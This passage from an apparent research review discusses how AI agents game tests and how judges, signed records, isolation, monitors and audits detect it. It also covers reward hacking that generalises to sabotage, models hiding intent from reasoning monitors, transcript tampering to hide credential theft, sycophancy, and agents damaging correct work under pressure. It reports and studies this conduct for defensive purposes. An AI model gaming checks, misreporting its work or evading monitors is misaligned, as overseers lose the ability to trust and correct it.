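Cheating is harder to detect in larger programs. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, model judges detected 86% to 89% of the cheats on puzzles but only 42% to 65% of those on software repairs. Some judges accepted plausible excuses, such as an agent's claim that it had kept incorrect behaviour for compatibility with older versions.

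Ghosh's judge caught all 55 cheats, while fixed rules caught 27. But the judge's job was easy, because the programs were short and Ghosh asked the agent after each run to report what it had changed, why, and anything the user should know. All 55 reports admitted the exception, so even a judge that read only the report caught every cheat. Before being asked, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned none of their 52 exceptions. Asking for such a report takes few resources and is clearly worth doing. But the wording of the question invited agents to confess, and they might be less forthcoming when they expect the reader to reject the work.

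### Tamper-proof records and isolation

A judge also needs a record that the agent can't alter. In Ghosh's system, a process outside the agent's reach signed every tool call, so any later change would fail verification. A separate process stopped the agent and ran hidden tests on a copy of its work. In a scripted demonstration, rewriting an editable transcript hid a stolen credential from a simple keyword judge, but the signed record still showed the theft.

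That demonstration shows that tampering could work, but not that models do it. Sonnet 5.5 never edited its transcript in the 40 runs where it could have. With so few runs, the true rate of tampering could still be as high as 8.8%.

The record was useful for other reasons. It showed three runs in which Sonnet had changed a test and then restored it, leaving no trace in the final files. It also showed five reports of success that the agent had written before running the tests, though it corrected all five before it finished. But the rules applied to the record missed the only cheat in those 40 runs, which a model judge caught. Ghosh sensibly recommends using both, by giving the signed record to a judge.

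Isolation works by removing whatever the agent could exploit. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) studied what agents do when they have no existing solution to find. Gui cut off network access and removed later versions of the code. Eight models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3, each made three attempts at each of 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects. They could read the code and propose a patch but not change anything.

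On 18 of the 20 tasks, at least one model searched for an existing solution. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui ran as a separate baseline, met the criteria on only one task, and Gui considers its behaviour there ordinary engineering. Isolation therefore kept the cheating from succeeding but didn't stop the attempts, which matters if the same model later works somewhere less secure.

Gui's definition of an attempt is rather broad. It includes some searches of the computer that an engineer might make to understand how the software fits together, and Gui had to excuse one group of them. Models may plausibly have learned this behaviour in training environments that leaked answers, but the study didn't observe any training. Gui also reports more attempts on harder tasks, but measures difficulty by the spread of rewards across runs. That spread is low both for tasks that models always fail and for tasks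 they always solve, so it doesn't rank difficulty reliably.

### Tests, rubrics, users and agents as rewards

In training, a developer has to choose which check the model will spend thousands of rounds trying to satisfy. *The Verification Horizon* judges a reward by whether it is cheap enough to use at scale, whether it reflects what the user wants, and whether it still works as the model improves. The Qwen Team tried four kinds:

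| Source of the reward | Kind of work | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, with a monitor for shortcuts | Repairs to real software | Passes without a detected shortcut rose from 40.2% to 60.5% |
| A model with a list of criteria | Web pages | Better pages when the system operated them in a browser |
| Reactions of users | Everyday software engineering | A gain of 13.3 points on one private benchmark |
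| An agent that inspects the whole program | Long projects | Better training data than a random selection |

These results are mainly useful for showing how each of the four rewards can go wrong. They don't rank the rewards, because each one was applied to different work.

For the software repairs, a monitor read the full history of each run and penalised signs that the agent had obtained the answer instead of working it out. After each stage of training, another agent inspected recent runs for new shortcuts and the developers updated the monitor. Averaged over three benchmarks, passes that involved a detected shortcut fell from 28.6% without the monitor to 0.6% with it. The total pass rate also fell, from 68.8% to 61.1%, so a developer who looked only at that rate would have chosen the model that cheated more.

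The same monitor supplied both the penalty and the final measurement, so any shortcut it didn't recognise counted as honest work. Ghosh cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor that read models' reasoning caught 95% of certain exploits, while one that saw only actions and outputs caught 60%. But with too much training against the reasoning monitor, models learned to hide their intentions and kept exploiting the tests. Similar hiding may partly explain the Qwen result, and only an independent check could rule this out.

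The rubric for web pages had about 26 criteria per task. Its rankings of eight models correlated well with people's rankings (0.81 to 0.91), but its scores matched people's judgments in only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. This low agreement is a serious weakness because training depends on individual scores. The reward was harder to exploit when it depended on what the page did. When judges saw only code and screenshots, the model learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. Length stayed stable and test scores rose further when the system clicked through each page and showed the judge what happened.

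Users know best what they wanted, but they seldom say whether they got it. In the Qwen Team's analysis, 76.6% of user turns after the opening request were neutral, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. A user who asked for an invoice may continue without comment because it is right or because she hasn't noticed that it is wrong. Training on her reaction could therefore encourage convincing mistakes. The Qwen Team separately recorded whether each complaint was fair, which protects against unfair criticism but doesn't catch cases where a user approves of faulty work.

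### When reward hacking spreads

Reward hacking can also affect how a model behaves outside programming. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this in November 2025 in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to exploit coding tests also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious people and reasoned about harmful goals.

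The most reliable remedy that MacDiarmid and colleagues tested was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model in its training instructions that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to exploit them, but it mostly doesn't develop the other misbehaviour. A plausible explanation is that rewarding an exploit teaches the model to misbehave in general only if the exploit was forbidden.

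Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with faulty tests. They gave the model hints about possible exploits and trained it five times under each condition. By the end, models that learned to exploit the tests did so almost every time. Their scores for other misbehaviour rose as the exploiting began, but scores did not rise in runs where the model never learned to exploit the tests. The measurements included conversations with an automated auditor and a staged scenario in which the model could frame a colleague. Inoculation kept the scores close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Training on the problems with the loopholes removed also avoided the increase.

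They then tried to protect the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as helpful to developers. Afterwards the model spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But once it learned to exploit the tests, its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had neither the documents nor the inoculation prompt. A model's stated beliefs can therefore be a poor guide to how further training will change it.

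The spread now has some independent support, at least in staged scenarios scored by another model. The evidence for inoculation is mixed. Jose and Stastny cite a second outside replication, by Golechha and colleagues (2026), which found no measurable benefit. Removing the loopholes is better where developers can find them, because an inoculated model still games its tests.

### Comparing the defences

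The table gives the measured effect of each defence on cheating. The first four results come from Zhong and colleagues and the next three from Ghosh.

| Defence | Work and model | Cheating before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Impossible repairs, several models | Fell to near zero |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | Impossible puzzles, GPT-5 | 92% to 1% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | Impossible repairs, GPT-5 | 66% to 54% |
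| A permitted way to stop and report a faulty task | Impossible repairs, GPT-5 | 54% to 9% |
| "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." | Impossible puzzles, Sonnet 5.5 | 22 of 60 to 1 |
| "This session is recorded." | Impossible puzzles, Sonnet 5.5 | 22 of 60 to 6 |
| A notice that an AI reviewer will look for cheating | Impossible puzzles, Sonnet 5.5 | 22 of 60 to 8 |

Hiding the tests appears to be the strongest defence against gaming, partly because of how the experiment was designed. A faulty test can be passed only with one particular wrong answer, which an agent that can't see the test is unlikely to produce by chance. Hiding the tests also lowered success on the original tasks. Making the tests readable but not editable restored that success and prevented agents from changing the tests, though other shortcuts remained.

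Instructions take almost no effort to add, and Ghosh found that they didn't measurably reduce honest passes (28 or 29 of 30 in every condition). But their effect varies greatly. The wording that nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on puzzles still left o3 cheating on 33% of them, and instructions did much less on larger repairs. The most effective sentence in Ghosh's study didn't mention an observer. Ghosh also falsely told Sonnet that one of its tools was unrecorded, and it cheated on 4 of 60 tasks but never through that tool. The prospect of detection therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole effect, although Ghosh tested only one model and four cheats are very few.

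Letting the agent report a faulty task gives it a legitimate option when it can't succeed. This reduced o3's cheating from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss of honest work, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised average cheating from 33% to 38%, while honest success rose only from 80% to 83%. The shop may still want its agent to retry, but it should inspect successes on later attempts more carefully.

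For the billing program, the shop could give the agent the written refund rules and a few example orders, and keep most of its tests where the agent can't reach them. A separate process would run those tests on a copy of the patch and keep a signed record for the reviewer. The agent should be free to report that a test looks wrong, and a person who knows the tax rules should decide whether it is. The studies measured most of these defences one at a time, so we don't know how much each would add to the others.

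## Spending scarce, slow or costly ground truth

A person who knows the tax rules can decide whether one test is faulty, but she can't read every reply the shop's agent sends to customers. Suppose the shop can afford a few hundred careful checks a month, while a model judge scores every reply. It can use those checks to measure the judge's bias and correct the judge's overall result.

### Correcting a judge with a random audit

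Suppose the judge passes 88% of 10,000 replies. The shop draws another 400 replies at random, and people with access to the payment records score them without seeing the judge's verdicts:

| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 316 | 44 | 360 |
| Judge fails | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 320 | 80 | 400 |

The judge passed 90% of these replies and people passed 80%, so the judge was 10 points too generous. Subtracting 10 points from 88% gives a corrected rate of 78%. This is a simple case of prediction-powered inference, a method introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. For an average, *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives the formula as

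θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃_i) + (1/n) Σ [Y_i − f(X_i)]

Here f is the judge's verdict (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) and Y is the human verdict. The first sum covers the N = 10,000 replies that only the judge scored, and the second covers the n = 400 audited ones.

The audit alone would give 80%. The corrected rate is lower because the judge passed 90% of the audited replies, compared with 88% of the others, which suggests that the audited replies happened to be slightly better than usual.

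The corrected rate is also more precise than the rate from the audit alone. The difference Y − f is −1 for 44 replies, +1 for 4 and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.11. The 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12/10,000 + 0.11/400), or about 3.3 percentage points. For the audit alone it is 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20/400), or 3.9 points. Without the judge, people would have to check about 560 replies to reach 3.3 points, so the 10,000 automatic verdicts saved about 160 human checks.

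A designer can also give the judge less weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) multiplies f by λ in both sums, where λ = 1 gives the formula above and λ = 0 ignores the judge. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and *PPI++* (2023) chooses λ automatically. In this example the best λ is about 0.75, which gives 78.5% plus or minus 3.2 points, so tuning λ makes little difference here.

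This approach doesn't require a good judge. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method with judges that were too generous, judges whose errors were strongly correlated, and judges that all failed on the same 8% of cases. The results stayed valid in every test because their validity comes from the random audit. Shared errors, which can make a panel of reviewers unreliable, only reduce the audit's efficiency.

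The saving can be very small, though. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compared judges' scores with workers' ratings, the judges added only a little precision. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a finding by Eyre and Madras that the correction sometimes does worse than the human labels alone when there are very few labels. The software that paper describes doesn't report judge statistics with fewer than 15 labels. That minimum is low, since 15 checks of the shop's replies alone would leave a margin of about 20 points.

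### Limits of an audit

The formula assumes that both sets of replies are random draws from the same source. If staff audit only replies that led to complaints, they will measure the judge's bias only on those replies. The shop can audit risky replies more often, provided it sets the audit probabilities in advance and weights the results. For example, if it audits 10% of large refunds and 1% of everything else, each audited large refund should count as 10 replies and each other audited reply as 100.

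The shop also mustn't tune the judge on the 400 audited replies. If it rewrites the judge's instructions until the judge agrees with people on those replies, the measured bias disappears there but may remain on all the others. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* describes an extreme case where recalibrating the judge on the labelled examples makes the correction computed from those same examples exactly zero.

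Sometimes the shop has only a collection of old replies that it knows were good or bad. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes a correction for this case. Let q be the judge's overall pass rate, s the share of good replies it passes and a the share of bad replies it passes. Then the true rate is

θ = (q − a)/(s − a)

With the numbers in the table, s is 316/320, or 98.75%, and a is 44/80, or 55%. The formula gives 0.33/0.4375, or 75.4%, with a margin of about 6.6 points. This is twice the margin of the first method, so the first method is better when the audit is random. The second method allows the share of good replies to differ between the old collection and the new replies, but it assumes that s and a are the same in both.

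The judge agrees with people on 88% of the audited replies, but these two rates also show that it passes more than half of the bad ones. This is not visible from overall agreement, because a judge that accepts nearly everything will look accurate whenever most of the work is good.

An audit estimates how many replies are wrong without identifying them. About 12% (44/360) of the replies the judge passed are probably bad, which is nearly 1,100 of the 8,800. The corrected rate can help the shop decide whether to release a new version of the agent, but someone still has to query the payment records to find out whether a particular refund went through.

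Finding no errors in an audit is also weaker evidence than it seems. If 1% of replies are wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 300 random checks is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean result is therefore still consistent with an error rate of up to about 1%, or 100 bad replies in 10,000. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean checks.

The correction applies only to one version of the agent, one judge and one mix of customers. Suppose developers train the agent on the judge's verdicts, and the judge's pass rate rises to 95% while the true rate falls to 75%. The old correction would give 85%, and only a new audit would reveal that the judge now overstates the true rate by 20 points. The shop should repeat the audit after every significant change, and occasionally when nothing seems to have changed. If it wants to check the results as they come in and stop once they are clear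 enough, it needs an "anytime-valid" method, because ordinary margins of error don't allow for repeated checks.

True answers can also be used in training. In Rentschler and Roberts' experiment, including them in 1% of evaluations largely prevented collapse. But a model can't be fairly tested on answers used to train it, so the shop should keep some true answers out of training and use them for measurement.

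### Rewards that arrive late

More money doesn't help when the outcome hasn't happened yet. The agent might estimate the probability that a customer will complain again within a month, but nobody can score that estimate until the month is over. Forecasting questions involve the same delay, and they are an example of how a late outcome can be used as a training reward.

Let p be the forecast and o the outcome, with 1 meaning that the event happened and 0 that it didn't. A suitable reward is

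r = 1 − (p − o)²

If the true probability is 30%, a forecast of 30% gets an average reward of 0.79, while a forecast of 0% gets 0.70. An honest probability always has the highest expected reward. If the reward depended only on whether the model guessed "yes" or "no" correctly, the model would have no reason to distinguish 30% from 5%.

Developers don't have to wait a month for each reward if they use questions about events that happened after the model's training data ends, because they already know the answers and the model doesn't. Any search tool has to return only pages from before the date of the question, but even an old page may contain a later update that reveals the result.

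Individual outcomes are also noisy. Suppose some events each have a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. The first scores only 0.01 higher per question on average, and the second scores higher whenever an event doesn't happen. It takes about 320 independent questions before the expected difference exceeds the usual 95% margin of error. A thousand questions about the same election would provide much less evidence than a thousand independent ones, because their outcomes are correlated.

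A forecast at least has a clear outcome. When a customer rates a conversation, the rating may depend on something the agent couldn't control.

### A customer-service model trained on its own failures

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a food-delivery company's live after-sales support service, where the team wanted to replace GPT-5.4 with a cheaper model of 31 billion weights. They decided against using customer satisfaction as a training reward because most customers never rate a conversation, and those who do may be rating a late courier or cold food. There is also no way to get a customer's rating for a replayed conversation.

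To find individual mistakes, a more capable outside model inspected the new model's finished conversations along with order records and tool results. It didn't see earlier quality labels or which version had written the replies. An independent reviewer had to confirm each failure. The system then classified the cause as the model, the company's written policy, a broken tool or the inspection. Only the model's errors became training data, because otherwise the model might learn to work around a broken tool.

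For each of these errors, the system found the first wrong decision and wrote a repair using only the information available to the model at the time. For example, if a tool reported that an order was "not picked up" and the agent told the customer that the restaurant was still preparing it, the repair could remove that claim but couldn't add an order status that only appeared later. Any system that trains on delayed outcomes needs this restriction, because a model trained with hindsight can learn to state things without evidence.

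Before release, each version had to match the deployed one on a combined score from 559 simulated cases. The score gave equal weight to the share of cases solved and the share without a confirmed mistake. The simulator recorded a refund only if the agent had carried out a valid refund action, whatever it told the customer. The process also required a live comparison with GPT-5.4 and a person's approval.

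| Version | Simulated cases solved | Cases with a confirmed mistake | Satisfaction relative to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V0, before the loop | 93.0% | 6.4% | −4.6 points |
| V1 | 93.1% | 4.4% | −8.0 |
| V2 | 94.6% | 4.7% | −4.9 |
| V3 | 95.3% | 4.5% | −3.1 |
| V4 | 95.2% | 4.1% | +0.3 |
| V5 | 94.1% | 2.0% | +1.7 |

The last two satisfaction differences are not statistically significant, so the new model probably matched GPT-5.4 rather than beating it. Each comparison was with GPT-5.4 serving other customers during the same period. The software around both models changed between versions, so a before-and-after comparison would have included the effects of those changes.

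Between V0 and V1, the combined score rose while the satisfaction gap widened from 4.6 to 8.0 points. The widening may be noise, since there were few ratings in the early periods, but it did not show up in the offline scores.

The fall in mistakes is harder to interpret. V5's rate of confirmed mistakes is much lower than GPT-5.4's 4.6%, but the inspection closely examines only selected cases, so mistakes in the others aren't counted. Jiang and colleagues therefore call the rate a conservative lower bound. For example, if inspectors confirmed 20 failures among the 100 most suspicious of 1,000 conversations, the reported rate would be 2%. If 2% of the other 900 were also bad, the true rate would be 3.8%. Jiang and colleagues haven't yet reported how well the inspection agrees with human labels. A random human audit that included unselected cases would make it possible to correct the reported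 rate.

The combined score was useful because a low mistake rate can be misleading on its own. One alternative training method taught the model to hand conversations to a person in the first turn. The resulting model made confirmed mistakes in 1.9% of cases, slightly fewer than V5, but solved only 15.1% of cases.

In the system that Jiang and colleagues present as self-improvement, the new model generated the experience it learned from, but outside models inspected the conversations, diagnosed the problems and wrote the repairs. During training, a copy of the new model with access to the diagnosis and repair acted as teacher. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the outside models' knowledge.

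### Selection by a simulated environment

In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, without a reward model or human graders to judge its work. The model wrote programs to free storage space on simulated computers, and runs that increased the available space became training data for the next version.

They trained three lines of models for 13 versions each. In separate tests, the share of total space freed rose from 3.1% to 16.6% for the line trained on all past successes, and from 3.4% to 9.0% for the line trained on the three most recent datasets. The third line, trained on its three best-performing earlier datasets, rose from 4.3% to 11.6% by its tenth version but then fell to 5.7%, so choosing datasets by their measured results didn't prevent decline.

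The experiment can't show which choice of data is best, because it ran only one line per method. All three lines followed the same procedure through version 5, but by then one was already freeing only about half as much space as the other two during data collection (6.7%, compared with 13.4% and 13.2%). Chance could therefore account for much of the later difference.

Free space is itself a proxy, so Dodgson and colleagues seem wrong to claim that their design makes it impossible to optimise one. A program can increase free space by deleting files that somebody needs, much as Park and Choi's agent could raise signups by removing email verification. When a model made the simulated system unusable, the experiment started a new system. "Survival" was also mostly a metaphor, since the researchers trained and replaced the models on their own schedule.

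In the later versions, two of the lines almost never wrote a program that worked on the first attempt during data collection, although most of their programs eventually ran. Dodgson and colleagues think the models had learned to fail deliberately to gain extra debugging turns for exploring. The training rule suggests a simpler explanation. Every step of a successful run became a training example, including the failed first attempt, and runs with debugging produced more examples. Failed first attempts could therefore spread even if they didn't help. Giving credit only to the steps that contributed to the result would help separate the two explanations.

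### When the work is research

An AI system can check free disk space within seconds and confirm a refund within days, but it may take years to learn whether a scientific idea is correct and useful. An automated research system therefore has a strong incentive to use a quicker check, such as a benchmark score or another model's review of its paper.

*Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that completing every step from idea to finished paper doesn't make the result science. It sets three further conditions. The work must meet several aims that no single score can replace, someone or something independent of the system must validate it, and other researchers must be able to challenge and reuse it.

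Wang and colleagues examined the design of 21 systems. In 17, a single score decided what to keep. Fifteen relied on validation that the researchers considered internal, and 19 ended with a score or paper and had no regular route for outside criticism. None of the 21 fully met any of the three conditions.

These numbers describe how the systems work and don't measure whether their findings are true. Wang and colleagues also seem to distinguish internal from external validation inconsistently. They count benchmark feedback as internal for a system that improves its own coding agent but scores on public leaderboards as external for another system, even though a program measures the result in both cases.

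Wang and colleagues acknowledge that outside validation is too slow to use in every round, so they recommend quick internal checks during the search and outside validation when the system is about to accept a claim. In Robin, a drug-discovery system they use as an example, agents choose candidate molecules, but the system treats a candidate as validated only after laboratory tests confirm the effect. They also argue that before a varied panel of models could replace such tests, someone would have to show that the panel is independent.

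In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference. The papers' original authors, who knew the problems well, judged the results. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both results.

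The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers, and the graders had already spent a long time on the same questions. However, the graders may have favoured the approach they had taken themselves. Two papers are far too few to estimate how often agents fail at research, but the graders' judgements are better evidence than a score from a model that has never worked on the problem.

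Ground truth is easier to get in mathematics because a program can check a complete formal proof. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of its Astra model. The model also wrote each argument in Lean, a language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. The check is independent of the model, so it doesn't matter that the same model wrote the proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, since a small translation error could turn a hard question into an easy one.

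Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI didn't report how many other problems it had tried without success. Without that number, it's hard to estimate how often the model succeeds, but the ten proofs are no weaker, because failed attempts don't affect whether a proof is valid. Unreported failures do matter for statistical results, because a result picked from a thousand experiments may be due to chance.

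Scarce experts have to check mathematical results that lack a formal proof. When OpenAI submitted attempts at ten research-level problems earlier in 2026, it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Its larger mathematics release that October included some results with machine-checked proofs and some without. Experts can concentrate on the formal statements for the machine-checked results, but they have to check the whole argument for the others.

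Wang and colleagues suggest that research systems record, for each claim, who or what validated it, which evidence the validator inspected, and whether the verdict changed what the system did next. If experts had checked only some of the results in a release, readers could use these records to see which ones still need expert review.

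## Testing whether external checks reduce approval-seeking

Customers and experts can check an answer, but they can also reward it for pleasing them. Suppose a customer writes to the shop's agent, "The 30 days for returns start when the parcel arrives, don't they?" In fact they start on the date of the order. If she rates the conversation immediately, "yes" will probably get a better rating than the correct answer, but probably not if she rates it a week later, after the shop has refused her refund.

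### How human feedback teaches agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the effect from the usual RLHF objective. Suppose the user holds a false belief, and every answer either agrees with it or corrects it. If agreeing earns d more reward than correcting, training changes the odds of agreement as follows:

odds after = odds before × e^(kd)

Here k is the strength of the optimisation, or 1/β in the earlier notation. If d is 0.2 and k is 5, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of e, or about 2.7. A model that agreed 50% of the time would then agree 73% of the time.

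A slight bias in the raters is enough to create a reward difference of 0.2. In the standard reward model, a rater prefers the agreeing answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the reward difference. This probability is 55% when d is 0.2. Raters who prefer agreement 55 times in 100 can therefore produce a model that agrees 73 times in 100.

The effect of the reward also depends on how often the model agreed before training. If it agreed only 2% of the time, the same reward would raise this to about 5%. A model that reliably gives the correct answer produces few agreeing answers for training to reinforce.

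Average rewards can hide an incentive to agree. Suppose corrections always get a reward of 0, while 95% of agreeing answers get −0.1 and the other 5%, which are unusually charming, get 1. Agreeing answers then get less on average than corrections. Weak optimisation (k = 0.5) reduces the share of answers that agree from 50% to 49.6%, but strong optimisation (k = 5) raises it to 89% by mostly reinforcing the few answers with very high rewards.

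Now suppose a check recognises that the belief is false and deducts 0.5 for agreeing with it. In the original example, d becomes −0.3 and agreement falls to 18%, but only on questions the check covers. If it covers 30% of the questions on which users hold false beliefs, and agreement stays at 73% on the rest, the average is still 57%. The check would have to cover about 42% of these questions to bring the average back to 50%. (This assumes that training on the covered questions doesn't change behaviour on the others.)

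A deduction of 0.2 would have been just enough to stop agreement from rising. Shapira and colleagues prove that the smallest sufficient deduction also keeps the model as close as possible to the ordinary RLHF result, but they didn't train a model with it. They cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy when the system selected the best of several answers. Whoever applies the deduction must also know that the user is wrong, or it would teach the model to contradict users who are right.

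Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement above correction. For each of many factual questions, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with the models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, selecting the highest-scoring of several ordinary answers increased sycophancy, and the increase grew with the number of answers. On the remaining questions, the same selection reduced sycophancy.

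Preference training can't be the only source of the behaviour. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families at different stages of training. Even models trained only to predict text moved towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and they moved more when the suggestion came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable stranger.

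The results were different for dropping a right answer when the user objected. The base models, which had no assistant training, mostly kept their answers after "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", while every version with assistant training dropped them more often than its base model. This difference appeared after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and before any preference training. Preference training then reduced the behaviour in the Tülu-3 family but increased it in OLMo-2. These were small models that answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, so the pattern may not hold for larger ones. Still, human preferences seem to amplify a tendency that models can also acquire in other ways.

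### When approval and accuracy separate

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) gave early evidence that raters reward agreement. As Shapira and colleagues summarise it, people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after the analysis controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

A model can also win approval by making wrong work more convincing, which a reviewer who looks only for flattery or agreement would miss. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems. After RLHF, the models convinced more people but didn't complete the tasks correctly more often. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems.

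The best-known public case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later because it flattered users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in offline tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead.

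Several things changed at once, so we can't tell from this case how much the ratings contributed. But user approval was a poor release test for this fault, since the users in the trial liked the model. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that feedback from the person who asked the question is especially risky, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it. OpenAI later trained with a reward signal aimed specifically at sycophancy, according to a document cited in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026).

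Shapira and colleagues consider their results a reason to try feedback that doesn't come from people. But Wang and colleagues point out that a model can learn to pander to an AI judge too.

Sycophancy remains common in more recent chatbots, although the measured rate depends on how people access them. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek through their consumer websites and through their APIs, the interfaces that programmers use. One test presented 1,000 personal conflicts from an online forum from both sides, with each narrator asking whether they were in the wrong. A model counted as sycophantic if it cleared both narrators. DeepSeek did this for 43% of the conflicts on its website and 82.3% through its API. But the websites were more sycophantic in most of the other comparisons, which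 also covered excessive validation and softened criticism.

The test can't fully separate sycophancy from leniency, because a very forgiving model would also clear both narrators, even if it didn't tend to side with whoever was asking. It does show that a developer who tests only the API may see very different behavior from what customers see.

### Giving the model access to the facts

The most favourable result for tools comes from *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), which tested whether Claude Opus 5 would adopt false claims about invented assignments of codes to items. In one run, the model could look up the correct assignment. It did so in all 144 conversations and adopted none of the 96 false codes. In later runs without the lookup, it adopted a false code presented as a tool result in 14 of 24 conversations on one day and 7 of 24 on another.

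The paper treats this apparently large effect as descriptive because the runs took place at different times and with different instructions about checking and declining to answer. The verifier was also always right, and the instructions invited the model to use it. Even zero errors in 96 cases is consistent with a true error rate of about 3%. The comparison only partly measures approval-seeking, because a model may believe a false tool result without trying to please anyone.

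Other evidence is less encouraging. *The Civilization Framework* (2026) cites a study, *Over-Searching*, in which access to retrieval made models worse at declining questions that had no answer or rested on a false premise. In Xiao and Yu's experiments, a user's wrong suggestion misled several models even though they could search. Xiao and Yu did not test the models without search, so their results show that search failed to prevent the effect, but not whether it reduced it.

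A tool can also become another source for the model to defer to. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) corrupted the results of web searches, code execution and delegated work. Agents often adopted the wrong results, even on questions they answered correctly without tools. Some questioned a result in their reasoning but still passed it on to the user without a warning. Prompts that told the agents to verify results reduced this overreliance while mostly preserving accuracy when the tools were right.

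Even with correct tools, the agent chooses what to report. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, warns that a sycophantic agent might present only the tool results that fit the user's view. For example, the shop's agent could find the returns policy and an exception for holiday orders, then mention only the exception to a customer who doesn't qualify for it.

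*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do as well as what they write. Its benchmark has 365 tasks in which an agent's work is correct, but someone later blames it for a fault. In one task, a manager wrongly blames a website's security certificate. One agent found no replacement available and recognised that removing the certificate would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway.

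The 14 models in the main comparison all ran in Claude Code. The worst, MiniMax-M2.7, damaged correct work in 60.06% of its runs. Stronger models often did damage after finding evidence that supported the existing work, so having relevant evidence wasn't enough. However, the facts that would have disproved the accusation were deliberately withheld from the agents. They could have kept the work and asked for more information, but they couldn't have settled the question by investigating further. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about how an agent would behave if it could look up the record that settles the question.

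A gate that could intervene before a harmful change reduced the damage by 74%. This is the clearest measured benefit of an outside control on an agent's response to pressure, but the gate used signals from the benchmark itself. The shop would have to build its own, which might be less accurate. Every accusation in the benchmark was also false, so an agent that refused all changes would have done no damage. A useful gate has to let the agent act on true complaints.

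### The August 2026 scaffolding study

In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) uses "scaffolding" to mean additional turns of conversation, and the models had no tools. The term usually means the software around a model, including its tools and memory, so the study may not directly answer whether agents are more sycophantic than chatbots.

Six older models judged whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine or invented. The user then asked the model to reconsider, contradicted its answer, or had it list arguments for and against before deciding again. Models changed 15.5% to 34% of their answers when contradicted, and 4% to 11% when asked only "Are you sure?" Average accuracy fell from 60.4% to 54.2% after the contradiction.

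Jittham's main measure is the increase in "truth-bias", the share of reviews that a model called genuine. This is a poor guide to sycophancy because the user always argued against the model's answer, so giving in would lower the share if the model had said "genuine" and raise it if the model had said "invented". Truth-bias also rose when the model only listed arguments and the user expressed no view.

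The study calls the contradictions false, but the user was right in the roughly 40% of cases where the model had been wrong. Because the models did better than chance, giving in would lower their accuracy even if they were just as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one.

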